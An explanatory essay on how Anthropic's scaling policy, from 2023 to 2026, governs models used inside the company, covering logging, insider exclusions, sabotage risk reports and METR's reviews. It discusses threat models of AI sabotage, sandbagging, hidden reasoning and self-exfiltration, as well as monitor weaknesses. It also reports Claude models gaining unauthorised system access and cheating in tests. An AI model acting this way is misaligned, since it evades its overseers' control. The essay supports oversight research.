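Self-reported gains are the least reliable of these measures. *wunan's shortform*, on LessWrong, quotes a thread whose writer pointed out that a median twofold gain and a mean above threefold, taken at face value, would put progress ahead of even the most aggressive published scenarios. The writer suspected that the figures were inflated. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown itself is out of date, but people may be no better now at judging their own speed.

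Even an accurate figure needs two conversions before it can be compared with the threshold. One is from tasks to jobs. If AI makes four fifths of someone's work ten times faster but doesn't speed up the rest, that person finishes everything in 28% of the time, a gain of about 3.6-fold. However fast the AI becomes, the gain can't exceed fivefold until it helps with the last fifth. Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold boost by November 2026. If that is true, no more than about 8% of their old workload still took them as long as before, but the AI would still fall short of replacing them.

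The other conversion is from jobs to progress, which also depends on computing power. In the simple model described in the previous section, doubling researchers' productivity makes the discovery of better algorithms only about 1.4 times as fast. So the gains reported for Opus 4.5 could have been real and still left Anthropic far from doubling its pace of progress. A much larger gain is evidence that the company is close to the threshold, but the conversion is too rough to determine whether it has crossed it.

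METR's assessment is better evidence than any of the surveys because it measures the pace directly, which avoids both conversions. It still doesn't settle whether the threshold has been crossed. Version 3.4 requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and also twice as fast as it would be now without AI. Suppose the pace has exactly doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would then be 1.2 times the old rate, and the actual pace would be only about 1.7 times that. On this reading, Anthropic would meet the first condition but not the second. If the pace had instead increased 2.9-fold, near the top of METR's range, and AI were still responsible for 80% of the increase, progress would be about 2.1 times as fast as without AI, and Anthropic would meet both conditions.

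Whether a model has crossed the threshold can therefore depend on where in METR's range of estimates the true value lies, and no survey or benchmark Anthropic has published is precise enough to narrow that range. The policy allows Anthropic to act on the progress it expects without waiting for better measurements, and the company did so in November.

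## What did the 2023 to 2025 versions require for models used inside the company?

Anthropic can take weeks to work out whether a model has crossed a threshold, and its staff may already be using the model by then. The policy has had rules for such use since 2023. Anthropic made those rules vaguer in 2024, and in 2025 it changed the policy so that it had to guard against fewer of its own employees.

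### The 30-day logging rule

Version 1.0's ASL-3 deployment measures covered both internal and external use. Most suited a product with customers, but one, "Internal usage controls", dealt only with use inside Anthropic and its distribution partners, the companies that offer its models to their own customers.

Under this measure, Anthropic would check internal use with the same automated detection it used to catch customers attempting catastrophic misuse. It would log every prompt and output and keep the logs for at least 30 days. It would monitor them for abnormal activity, including harmful use and "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions", and respond promptly to any alarm.

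Internal use included red-teaming, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and other research, even when the outputs only served as training data. This was a substantial promise, because a model in training can produce enormous numbers of outputs that nobody reads. It was also stricter than the rule for customers, whose logs could stay in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic planned to explore exceptions for some low-risk customer uses but mentioned none for its own use.

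Of all the ASL-3 measures, monitoring the logs was probably the likeliest to catch a model trying to escape during internal use.

However, the logging rule never applied to any model, because Anthropic had no ASL-3 models before version 2.0 removed the rule. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards seven months later. It may have kept such logs voluntarily.

At ASL-2, the measures mostly concerned products. Anthropic ran its misuse classifier on its chat website and API and through its partners. It would consider switching the classifier off only in a few extremely low-risk cases involving its own personnel.

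Anthropic had sketched much stricter measures for ASL-4. An alarm during internal or external use should start a shutdown procedure, and red-teamers should confirm that the model couldn't do harm faster than the alarms could detect it. Anthropic did not carry these measures into versions 2.0 to 2.2.

### From red-teaming to access controls

In version 2.0, Anthropic's Deployment Standards still covered employees and its Security Standards applied from development onward, but Anthropic changed the requirements for internal use at ASL-3.

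Version 1.0 required each ASL-3 deployment to withstand red-teaming by world-class experts, who would probably spend many dozens of hours per topic trying to get seriously dangerous help from it. The ASL-3 measures also applied to internal outputs, so, read literally, the policy required a model to pass this test before staff could use it. Version 2.0 required red-teaming only for "generally accessible systems". For internal use, safety testing and use by sufficiently trusted users, it instead required "a combination of access controls and monitoring".

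Anthropic called this a clarification, with some justification. Version 1.0 listed red-teaming as an example of internal use, so read literally, it required a model to withstand expert red-teaming before the experts could get any output from it. Exempting the testers would have solved that problem, but Anthropic also exempted employees who use a model for ordinary work.

The ASL-3 Deployment Standard in version 2.0 had a separate criterion for trusted users, which let Anthropic give them a version of the model with reduced safeguards. Anthropic first had to set criteria for when this was appropriate and demonstrate that other controls provided "equivalent levels of assurance". The standard suggested vetting, secure access, monitoring, log retention and incident response plans, but required none of these in particular. Version 1.0 had a narrower provision that let a few vetted outsiders use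 a model's dangerous abilities for work that needed them, such as cancer research.

The trusted-user criterion doesn't mention employees. Only the changelog connects the criterion with internal use, and it lists internal use and trusted users as separate items. So it is unclear whether an employee had to qualify as trusted or working at Anthropic was enough.

Access controls and monitoring are sensible safeguards for staff use. Anthropic knows who its employees are and can see what they do on its systems, and a filter that blocks questions about dangerous biology would get in the way of the people who test models for that knowledge. But this approach relies on good monitoring, and Anthropic had just removed most of the detail about monitoring from the policy. It replaced 30 days of log retention with "any necessary retention of logs", and no longer promised to log all internal use or to look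 for unexpected actions by the model.

Anthropic didn't list these losses individually in the changelog. It said generally that it had made the ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" so that it could adapt them. For the Deployment Standard, it chose robustness against persistent attempts at misuse as the outcome. A model acting on its own initiative isn't misuse, so the standard no longer included monitoring for it.

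When Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described the safeguards for outsiders in much more detail than those for staff. Outside organisations can get exemptions from some of the classifiers if they have an established relationship with Anthropic, basic security measures and a record of following its usage policy. Anthropic can switch the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse. The document gives no comparable account of which safeguards applied when Anthropic's own engineers used the model.

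| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are staff covered? | Yes, through rules on internal outputs | Yes, as internal users | As in 2.0 |
| Red-teaming for internal use at ASL-3 | Required, on a literal reading | Access controls and monitoring instead | As in 2.0 |
| Logs of internal use at ASL-3 | Everything, for at least 30 days | As long as "necessary" | As in 2.0 |
| Protection against the model's own actions | Monitoring of internal logs at ASL-3 | An affirmative case expected at the AI research threshold | An affirmative case required at AI R&D-4 |
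| Insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | None by name | Highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Anyone working for a state, and anyone with access to systems that process weights |

### Did testing have to finish before staff could use a model?

None of these versions expressly required Anthropic to test a model before staff used it. Anthropic scheduled tests based on how much a model's abilities had grown and how much time had passed, and first use by staff did not trigger a test. Anthropic could have let its engineers use a model during the month or so that version 2.0 suggested for testing, or during a longer delay, without breaking any explicit rule.

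In version 2.0, Anthropic wrote that it may "deploy or store" a model if the model is far enough below the thresholds or has the required safeguards. This makes more sense as a summary of what follows once the test results are in than as a requirement to test first, because Anthropic couldn't test a model it wasn't allowed to store.

The argument for a stricter reading depends on the word "deploy". Before deploying a model, Anthropic had to share its decision to do so with the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If giving a model to employees counts as deploying it, the assessment had to come first. The definition of Deployment Standards supports this reading because it includes employees among the users. But in the same version, Anthropic also contrasted deploying a model publicly with "training or limited deployments", and it never specified which of these covered everyday use by staff.

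Version 1.0 came closer to requiring tests before internal use, because Anthropic had to test models during training as well as afterwards. A model that had grown fourfold halfway through training would have had at least one round of tests before anyone could use the finished version. Version 2.0 lacked version 1.0's safety buffer, so a model could be over a threshold throughout the weeks when staff were using it and testing was still under way.

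By late 2025, Anthropic had a practical reason to let some staff use a model before its assessment was complete. It was judging the AI research threshold largely by asking employees whether the model could do a junior colleague's job, and they couldn't answer well without having used it. A rule that limited early use to a small group, with full logging, would have preserved this main source of evidence, which a ban on all internal use before the assessment was complete would have removed.

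### The gap around sabotage

The Deployment Standards in versions 2.0 to 2.2 targeted misuse by people, and neither AI research threshold required a higher Deployment Standard. The Security Standard didn't address threats from the model either, because Anthropic's list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand included criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and some state programmes, but not the AI model itself.

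Some of the security measures could hinder a misbehaving model anyway. Anthropic had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its models' weights. Because the weights are very large files, a low enough limit gives the company time to notice a theft in progress. The limit would slow a model copying itself out as much as it would slow a human thief.

Other measures give less protection against a model than against a person. As part of the same upgrade, Anthropic tightened its reviews of code changes in the repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure. To keep its engineers productive, it used Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This is a reasonable way to guard against a hacker who slips in a malicious change, but if Claude is sabotaging the code, the model reviewing a change may be the same one that wrote it.

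Outsiders would also have learned little about a model that Anthropic used but didn't release. Under versions 2.0 to 2.2, Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its assessments when it deployed a model. For a model kept for training or limited deployments, Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it currently expected it would "likely instead share evaluation details with a relevant U.S. Government entity", but it didn't promise to do so. It did commit to notify the government if any model, public or not, needed more than ASL-2 protection, but the notice could be very short.

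Withholding some details about unreleased models would have left the public with the least information about the models that mattered most for the AI research threshold. There are still good reasons to withhold some details, since they could help competitors or attackers.

### Which insiders did version 2.2 exclude?

Versions 2.0 and 2.1 required controls against "most insider risk" at ASL-3. The only insiders that Anthropic left out were highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised. In version 2.2, it replaced "most" with "basic" and defined two groups:

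- **Basic insider risk** comes from someone who has neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process model weights.
- **Sophisticated insider risk** comes from someone who has permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access.

Of the two groups, Anthropic had to protect the weights only against basic insiders. The term "sophisticated" is confusing because the definition depends on access, not skill. A skilled hacker in the finance department would be a basic insider, while a careless engineer who works with the weights would be a sophisticated one. The definitions also overlap, since an employee who could request access but doesn't currently have it fits both. Anthropic presumably meant to exclude that person from the requirement.

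Anthropic still restricted these employees' access to the weights after the exclusion. It described a two-party control system at the time, in which anyone who needed access had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. But Anthropic no longer had to show that such controls would stop a determined employee with this access from stealing the weights.

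Anthropic gave a separate reason for each threshold that required ASL-3 security. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably gets around a model's safeguards) than through theft. The "relatively small number of employees" capable of theft therefore made little difference to the risk. For AI R&D-4, it relied on the argument described earlier, that the threat was sabotage by AI systems, not theft.

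The weapons argument is fairly good. Stopping a trusted engineer from stealing is burdensome, because it may require a second person to inspect every command the engineer runs, or cutting the systems off from the internet. If the main danger lies elsewhere, that may not be worth the burden. But a single theft could give many people access to an unguarded model if the thief published the weights or sold copies.

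The argument for AI R&D-4 is much weaker. Critics pointed out at the time that theft of such a model would still be dangerous. If sabotage is the main threat, one would expect Anthropic to add protection against it while reducing protection against theft, but version 2.2 left the affirmative case unchanged and added no new protection against sabotage.

Critics also questioned how small the change was. On its updates page, Anthropic called it a "minor revision" to a footnote. It didn't explain what counts as a system that processes weights. If the term covers everything except a tightly restricted interface, a large share of the technical staff might fall outside the standard. The exclusion could also weaken protection against outsiders such as criminal groups, which were still in scope and often break in by taking over an employee's account. Two-party control partly addresses this, since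 one stolen account shouldn't be enough to reach the weights.

### The timing

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. The next day, one outside researcher complained that Anthropic had quietly weakened its requirements just before it had to meet them.

The critic had a more specific worry about compliance. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could not rule out that a model had reached the weapons threshold. If Anthropic concluded this about Opus 4 before 14 May, its security had to meet the older, stricter standard until that date. The critic asked why Anthropic would have changed the standard if its defences already met it.

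Anthropic may still have complied. It could have used stricter temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or it could have reached its conclusion about Opus 4 after 14 May. The second would also be a concern, because it would leave barely a week between the decision and the release.

Anthropic wrote that it had decided to launch Opus 4 under ASL-3 before knowing whether the model needed it, so that it could develop and test the safeguards early. The policy allowed this precaution. But Anthropic also acknowledged that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, and in that case the policy made the safeguards compulsory, whatever the company's original motive. In the same document, Anthropic repeated that sophisticated insiders were out of scope, but it did not say how many employees this covered or when it had made the decision about Opus 4.

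The timing suggests that Anthropic found the old standard hard to meet, or at least found it hard to prove compliance, but it doesn't show that the company broke its rules. The same critic credited Anthropic with publishing the change and its reasons, and thought that most other AI companies had weaker security commitments. But the critic objected more broadly that outsiders had to take compliance on trust, and wanted more outside auditing and public risk assessment before anyone relied on such policies.

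### An example: two months of use before release

Suppose Anthropic finishes training a model with four times the effective compute of the last one it tested. Staff begin using it the next day, and the company releases it 60 days later. The tests take 30 days and show that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon and could also replace an entry-level researcher.

For the first 30 days, the three versions differ little in practice. Anthropic doesn't yet know what the model can do, so it applies ASL-2 safeguards, and none of the versions explicitly bars staff from using the model. Under version 1.0, the buffer should at least have meant the model had not yet reached the danger point.

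From day 31, the differences are larger. Under version 1.0, the weapons result makes this an ASL-3 model, so Anthropic must log all internal use, keep each log for at least 30 days, and watch for unexpected actions by the model. A record from day 31 would still exist the day before the release. Read literally, version 1.0 would also require staff to stop ordinary work with the model until it had passed red-teaming.

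Under version 2.0, the weapons result requires both ASL-3 standards. Staff can keep using a less restricted version of the model if Anthropic has suitable access controls and monitoring. Anthropic decides how long to keep the logs. The research ability requires at least ASL-3 security, which the weapons result already requires.

Two months is long enough for the misuse that worried Anthropic most. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) identifies the main threat as an amateur who asks a model dozens of questions over weeks or months. An employee with an unfiltered model would have that opportunity. Anthropic has far fewer employees than customers and can watch them more closely, but the protection then depends on monitoring that the policy no longer describes.

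Under version 2.2, ASL-3 security no longer has to withstand employees who can get access to the weights, and Anthropic must also write an affirmative case because the model has reached AI R&D-4. The policy allowed Anthropic to deploy a model above a threshold only once the required safeguards, or adequate interim measures, were in place. If staff use counts as deployment, the case is due as soon as the results arrive on day 31. If it doesn't, Anthropic could wait until the release on day 60, and by then the model would have had two months to carry out the internal sabotage that the case is supposed to address.

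If the model had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold but not the weapons threshold, version 2.2 would have required ASL-3 security and the affirmative case, but the ASL-2 Deployment Standard would still have governed how staff used it. Anthropic would normally have published a summary of the assessment on day 60, but it would not have had to publish one if it had decided to keep the model for its own researchers.

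## What has Anthropic disclosed about internally used models since 2025?

Version 2.1 required Anthropic to write an affirmative case only once a model reached AI R&D-4, and Anthropic never declared that one had. It also knew of no other frontier developer that had published a complete case of this kind, so in 2025 it wrote one for practice.

### The pilot report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 as it stood in summer 2025. The report defined sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and it excluded deliberate misuse by people.

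They called the pilot a risk report because it described how much risk existed and did not argue that Anthropic had met a target. The policy required an affirmative case explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risks "to acceptable levels". The pilot did not include that explanation, which may be the hardest part because Anthropic had never said what level was acceptable.

The argument starts from three claims about Opus 4:

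- It is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

If these claims are true, a long secret plan is unlikely to succeed. The model would make mistakes or leave evidence, and a few clear attempts could lead Anthropic to withdraw or modify it. The claims are less reassuring about a single harmful act, which doesn't require sustained effort or a stable goal.

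Bowman and colleagues then examined nine ways sabotage could set up a catastrophe. For each, they estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest step would be, and rated the main protections weak, moderate or strong. Seven of the nine concern use inside Anthropic. The company expects to give its models powerful access before anyone else does, and sabotage there could affect later AI systems the most.

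Anthropic rated monitoring as weak protection against a model deliberately doing slightly poor work on safety research, because each instance would look like an ordinary mistake. It relied more on the model's lack of a consistent goal and on people still taking part in every critical piece of research. It thought such poor work was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a particular experiment. It rated monitoring as strong protection against a model trying to copy itself out of the company. Anthropic was least able to rule out a model leaking confidential information to harm the company, but it thought a leak would contribute much less to a catastrophe than the other pathways.

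The pilot also described how Anthropic monitored its staff's use of the model, which the policy no longer covered in any detail. A trial automated system monitored a large majority of internal use of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and people audited a small part of that use. Engineers reviewed code before it entered shared codebases. Anthropic also relied on employees to notice and report odd behaviour, especially in a model's first days.

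Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no probability because the team did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on a figure.

The conclusion would hold for a later model only under certain conditions. Anthropic would have to reconsider it if, for example, a model's reasoning had improved by at least three months' worth of progress at the early-2025 pace, or if fewer than 25 technical staff could see what the model was doing in a sensitive setting. Claude Opus 4.1 met the conditions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, and Anthropic had already released both when it published the pilot on 28 October.

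### METR's review of the pilot

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR both reviewed the pilot. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the pilot's lead author said that METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic and could request information directly from many parts of the company. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes unusually good access. METR's reviewers read the unredacted report, interviewed key employees, and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it. They thought the redactions were small and reasonable.

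METR agreed that the risk was very low. It disagreed mainly about hidden reasoning: it thought Opus 4 could in theory do significant misaligned reasoning without Anthropic's tests making this obvious, though it considered this unlikely. It also thought a misaligned model might have strategic reasons to appear less capable than it was, a possibility Anthropic had largely dismissed.

Bowman and colleagues revised the report in response to METR's review. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed three and nine. Bowman and colleagues said the two reviews led to substantial changes in their account of the threats and to changes in how Anthropic trains its models. They published the report before all the disagreements were settled, which let readers see where the reviewers were unconvinced.

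### The Opus 4.6 report

With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write sabotage reports on clearly stronger models. These reports had to meet the AI R&D-4 standard even if the model was below that threshold. The promise first applied to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic judged to be below the threshold. Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* for the model on 10 February 2026.

Anthropic used the model internally before releasing it, and the report came out shortly after the release. If an affirmative case is meant to decide whether staff can safely use a model, this one came too late.

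It was also harder to argue that Opus 4.6 was safe than it had been for Opus 4. Opus 4.6 was highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a specialist hours, and Anthropic used it heavily for research, model training and security, sometimes with no human operator. Two of the pilot's three claims had concerned what the model couldn't do, but Anthropic could no longer rely as much on such limits. In the new report, it concentrated on whether the model had coherent dangerous goals, meaning ones it would pursue consistently across many situations.

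The table sets out the claims in both reports, with METR's verdicts.

| Report | Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot (Opus 4) | Unreliable at highly complex tasks | Agree |
| Pilot (Opus 4) | Can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Mostly agree |
| Pilot (Opus 4) | Unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Mostly agree |
| Opus 4.6 | Current training is relatively unlikely to produce coherent dangerous goals | Mostly agree |
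| Opus 4.6 | The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 | The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain |
| Opus 4.6 | Its limits make ambitious harm very difficult under existing security and monitoring | Agree |

Anthropic based the first Opus 4.6 claim partly on experience with earlier models. People had used Opus 4.5 widely without finding warning signs, and Opus 4.6 was similar to it. Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't use this argument for every future model, because it depends on each model being similar to its predecessor.

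Anthropic also had Opus 4.5 score each training environment from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage a model to seek power or pursue sweeping goals in the real world. No environment scored above 18. The scan failed on about 4% of environments, and Anthropic told METR that people had checked those for anything more worrying. This evidence is useful, but it depends on one Claude model accurately judging the environments used to train another.

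The report covered eight pathways, omitting the one about leaks, and the rating was again "very low but not negligible". The model was much more capable than Opus 4 and had much wider access, yet it received almost the same rating. That is possible if safeguards and evidence about alignment improved enough to compensate, but the rating then depends heavily on that evidence.

### METR's doubts about Opus 4.6

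METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted the overall rating but disagreed with the reasoning on two major points. One concerned the alignment evidence, where METR thought Anthropic had not investigated thoroughly enough whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. METR also pointed to persistent cheating and to some low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and thought there might be more.

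The other concerned the model's abilities. Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on how much Opus 4.6 could do independently was the same survey of 16 employees it had used for AI R&D-4. METR didn't think a survey like this would reliably detect dangerous new abilities, and wanted more predictions that a test could prove wrong.

The "uncertain" verdict in the table is about whether the assessment would probably have found dangerous goals if the model had them. METR agreed that the assessment had found none, but that finding is reassuring only if the assessment was likely to detect them.

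METR (2026) wrote in its March summary that it would have been less confident overall if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. An unreleased model has no such record of public use. Only the company's own staff can find its faults, and outsiders can't check what they find.

### What version 3 requires

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 report, version 3.0 of the policy required Anthropic to report publicly on some internal models. Previously, Anthropic had only expected that it would probably share details of unreleased models with the US government.

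Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering all its public models every three to six months. Under version 3.0 of the policy, the report must also cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Any internal model that Anthropic deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" qualifies automatically. Anthropic does not say how large "large-scale" is, or whether research still counts as fully autonomous if a person approves the plan at the start.

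Anthropic has 30 days from determining that a model qualifies to publish a discussion of how the model changes the previous Risk Report's analysis. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination. If staff began using a model on 1 March and Anthropic decided on 10 April that it qualified, the discussion would be due by 10 May, ten weeks after staff began using the model.

The duty only requires Anthropic to report, so staff can use the model before and after the discussion appears, whatever it says. The next Risk Report must then explain how Anthropic decided to use the model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable. Having to explain this might embarrass Anthropic into being careful, but the explanation comes after the company has taken the risk.

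### How the rule changed by version 3.4

By July 2026, Anthropic had rewritten most of this.

| | Version 3.0 | Version 3.4 | Effect on disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that can bring an internal model into scope | All the policy's threshold risks, including chemical and biological weapons | Only high-stakes misalignment and automated research | Narrower |
| Amount of risk | "Significant risks" beyond the comparison models | Risks that "significantly exceed" theirs | Unclear, possibly wider |
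| Comparison for Risk Reports | Public models | Models covered by an earlier Risk Report | Wider in some cases, narrower in others |
| Comparison for the 30-day rule | Public models | All models whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | Usually narrower |
| Large-scale autonomous research | Always in the Risk Report, and always triggers the 30-day rule | Always in the Risk Report, but triggers the 30-day rule only if the model's risks are high enough | Narrower |
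| Cut-off date | Publication of the Risk Report | A coverage date up to 30 days earlier | Later disclosure of the newest models |

The new wording on the amount of risk could widen the duty. If a model poses a small risk that is several times greater than before, that risk could "significantly exceed" the old one without being significant in itself.

The new comparison can bring some internal models into the scope of Risk Reports and take others out. If Anthropic has released a much stronger model since its last Risk Report, an internal model about as risky as that release would be out of scope under version 3.0, because it adds little to the public one. Version 3.4 would put it in scope because it goes well beyond anything in the earlier report. But once a Risk Report has covered an internal model, the next report may be able to leave it out, even if it is still riskier than anything the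 public can use. The next report would still have to cover the model if Anthropic used it for large-scale autonomous research.

Under the 30-day rule, risk could rise in a series of small steps without triggering a prompt disclosure. Suppose, for illustration, that a 50% increase in risk counts as significant and that the riskiest public model has a risk score of 1.0. An internal model at 1.6 triggers a discussion. A second internal model at 2.1 is more than twice as risky as the public model, so version 3.0 would require another discussion. Under version 3.4, Anthropic compares the second model with the first internal model, whose risks it has already analysed. That increase is only 31%, so nothing is due until the next Risk Report at the earliest.

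There is a reasonable case for this change, since a second discussion would often repeat most of the first, but the case is weaker for autonomous research. Under version 3.0, the way Anthropic used a model could trigger a discussion within 30 days, whereas version 3.4 requires one only if the model itself poses significantly more risk. Anthropic could therefore hand much more of its research to a model it had already analysed without having to disclose this promptly.

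According to Anthropic's changelog, version 3.3 introduced the revised rules for reports on single models, and version 3.4 introduced the coverage date. Anthropic explains that the coverage date is meant to avoid rushing analysis of very recent changes into a long report. That is sensible, provided that the 30-day rule catches important models in the meantime. Anthropic does not mention in the changelog that weapons risks no longer bring an internal model into scope.

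### From the February report to the August report

The February 2026 Risk Report, the first under version 3 of the policy, assessed several kinds of catastrophic risk, considering both the abilities of Anthropic's models and the company's safeguards. It rated the misalignment risk "very low". Its argument about automated research, which METR reviewed, concerned Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so that section does not cover any stronger internal model.

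The next major disclosure came in April with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered how the company monitored the model's training and which of its abilities would matter if it were misaligned, such as keeping secrets and reasoning in ways that people can't read. Three days later, Anthropic corrected the document to narrow two of its claims. One correction clarified that testers had tried to defeat one key component of the training monitoring, not the whole system. The other limited certain passages about risk to failures like those seen in Mythos Preview, rather than every future alignment problem.

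In June, the system card for Mythos 5 called the alignment risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in the body. Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. Seven weeks later, it raised the company-wide rating to "low".

That rating came in the August Risk Report, which Anthropic published on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July, the earliest that version 3.4 allowed. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company attributed the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents and did not plan to slow development broadly.

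The report described an internal model, "Model 2", that Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 and had no plan to release. In a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic might be keeping the model internal because it is specialised for the company's own work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors move faster.

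The clearest benefit of version 3's reporting rule so far is that the public now knows Anthropic's researchers had a stronger model than its customers did, and roughly how much better it was at research tasks.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code entering Anthropic's production codebases. The pilot had relied on people to review that code, and a large increase in AI-written code gives them much more to check.

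### The incidents behind the higher rating

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were taking part in security evaluations, deliberately without their usual cyber safeguards. An outside company's test environment was misconfigured, so the models could reach the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the Institute's own tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

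These incidents are limited evidence about ordinary work at Anthropic, because the testers had removed safeguards and were looking for hacking ability. But internal use can also involve models with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. The incidents weaken any argument that assumes a test environment will contain what happens inside it.

Both announcements came after the August report's coverage date. Version 3.4 allows a Risk Report to include more recent information but doesn't guarantee its completeness. Anthropic took the incidents into account in this report. A strict cut-off would have left its most important change of rating out of date on the day of publication.

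The August report also disclosed that Anthropic had run contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the chats took place over eleven months, which works out to about 400,000 a day. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 of the policy had allowed Anthropic to relax safeguards for trusted users if it used other controls instead, but use on this scale is hard to supervise closely.

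The disclosure fits another rule in version 3, which requires each Risk Report to describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous report. The rule is valuable for covering internal use because it applies regardless of how capable a model is, and a company can create a serious risk by leaving a filter off an ordinary model.

### Checks before staff use a new model

Like the earlier versions, Version 3 does not require a model to pass any test before staff use it, but Anthropic has adopted some checks in practice.

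In the pilot, Anthropic required an alignment audit of any new model used widely inside the company before the report's conclusions could apply to that model. Small-scale use could begin before the audit if a person closely supervised anything the model did with real-world effects. Staff usually adopted new models gradually over several days or weeks before most used them by default, although Anthropic noted that this was not a strict rule.

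Anthropic set aside 24 hours to review Mythos Preview's alignment before opening an early version to widespread internal use, which it had not done for earlier models. A day is enough to run many automated tests and stop a model that behaves badly in obvious ways, but it is much too short to learn what a model does over weeks of real work. METR's confidence in its conclusion about Opus 4.6, a less capable model, was based partly on weeks of public use.

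The 14-day wait that Amodei announced in November is longer, but it applies only to using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Neither check appears in version 3.4, so Anthropic could shorten or drop either without changing the policy.

Outside scrutiny has begun to cover internal use too. METR ran a pilot assessment of several developers, including Anthropic, and published the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Unlike in some of METR's earlier arrangements, the companies had no right to approve the industry-level report before publication. METR warned that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and recommended that outsiders assess every developer's internal use at regular intervals. An Anthropic employee also started a separate project in which METR tested some of the company's defences.

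### What California law requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large frontier developers, including Anthropic, to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer assesses and manages risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must also explain how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company.

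The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request, so state officials may learn about an internal model that falls outside the RSP's reporting rule without the public finding out.

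Developers must report some internal events sooner. One is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer has 15 days to report this to the state, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Like the RSP's reporting rule, these provisions don't stop a developer from using a model while it prepares its report.

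Anthropic keeps these duties out of the RSP. Its Transparency Hub lists the RSP and a Frontier Compliance Framework as separate documents. Anthropic says in version 3.4 that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, and that separate compliance frameworks address laws that define the term more precisely.

Under SB 53, catastrophic risk covers certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic reserves the term for much larger harms in its RSP. An internal model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under California law without coming close to the RSP's definition.

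The separation also affects what happens if Anthropic breaks a commitment. If the commitment was in its compliance framework, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Missing the RSP's 30-day deadline would not by itself break the law unless the compliance framework contained the same deadline. However, SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This prohibition covers what Anthropic says in a Risk Report about the dangers of its internal models.
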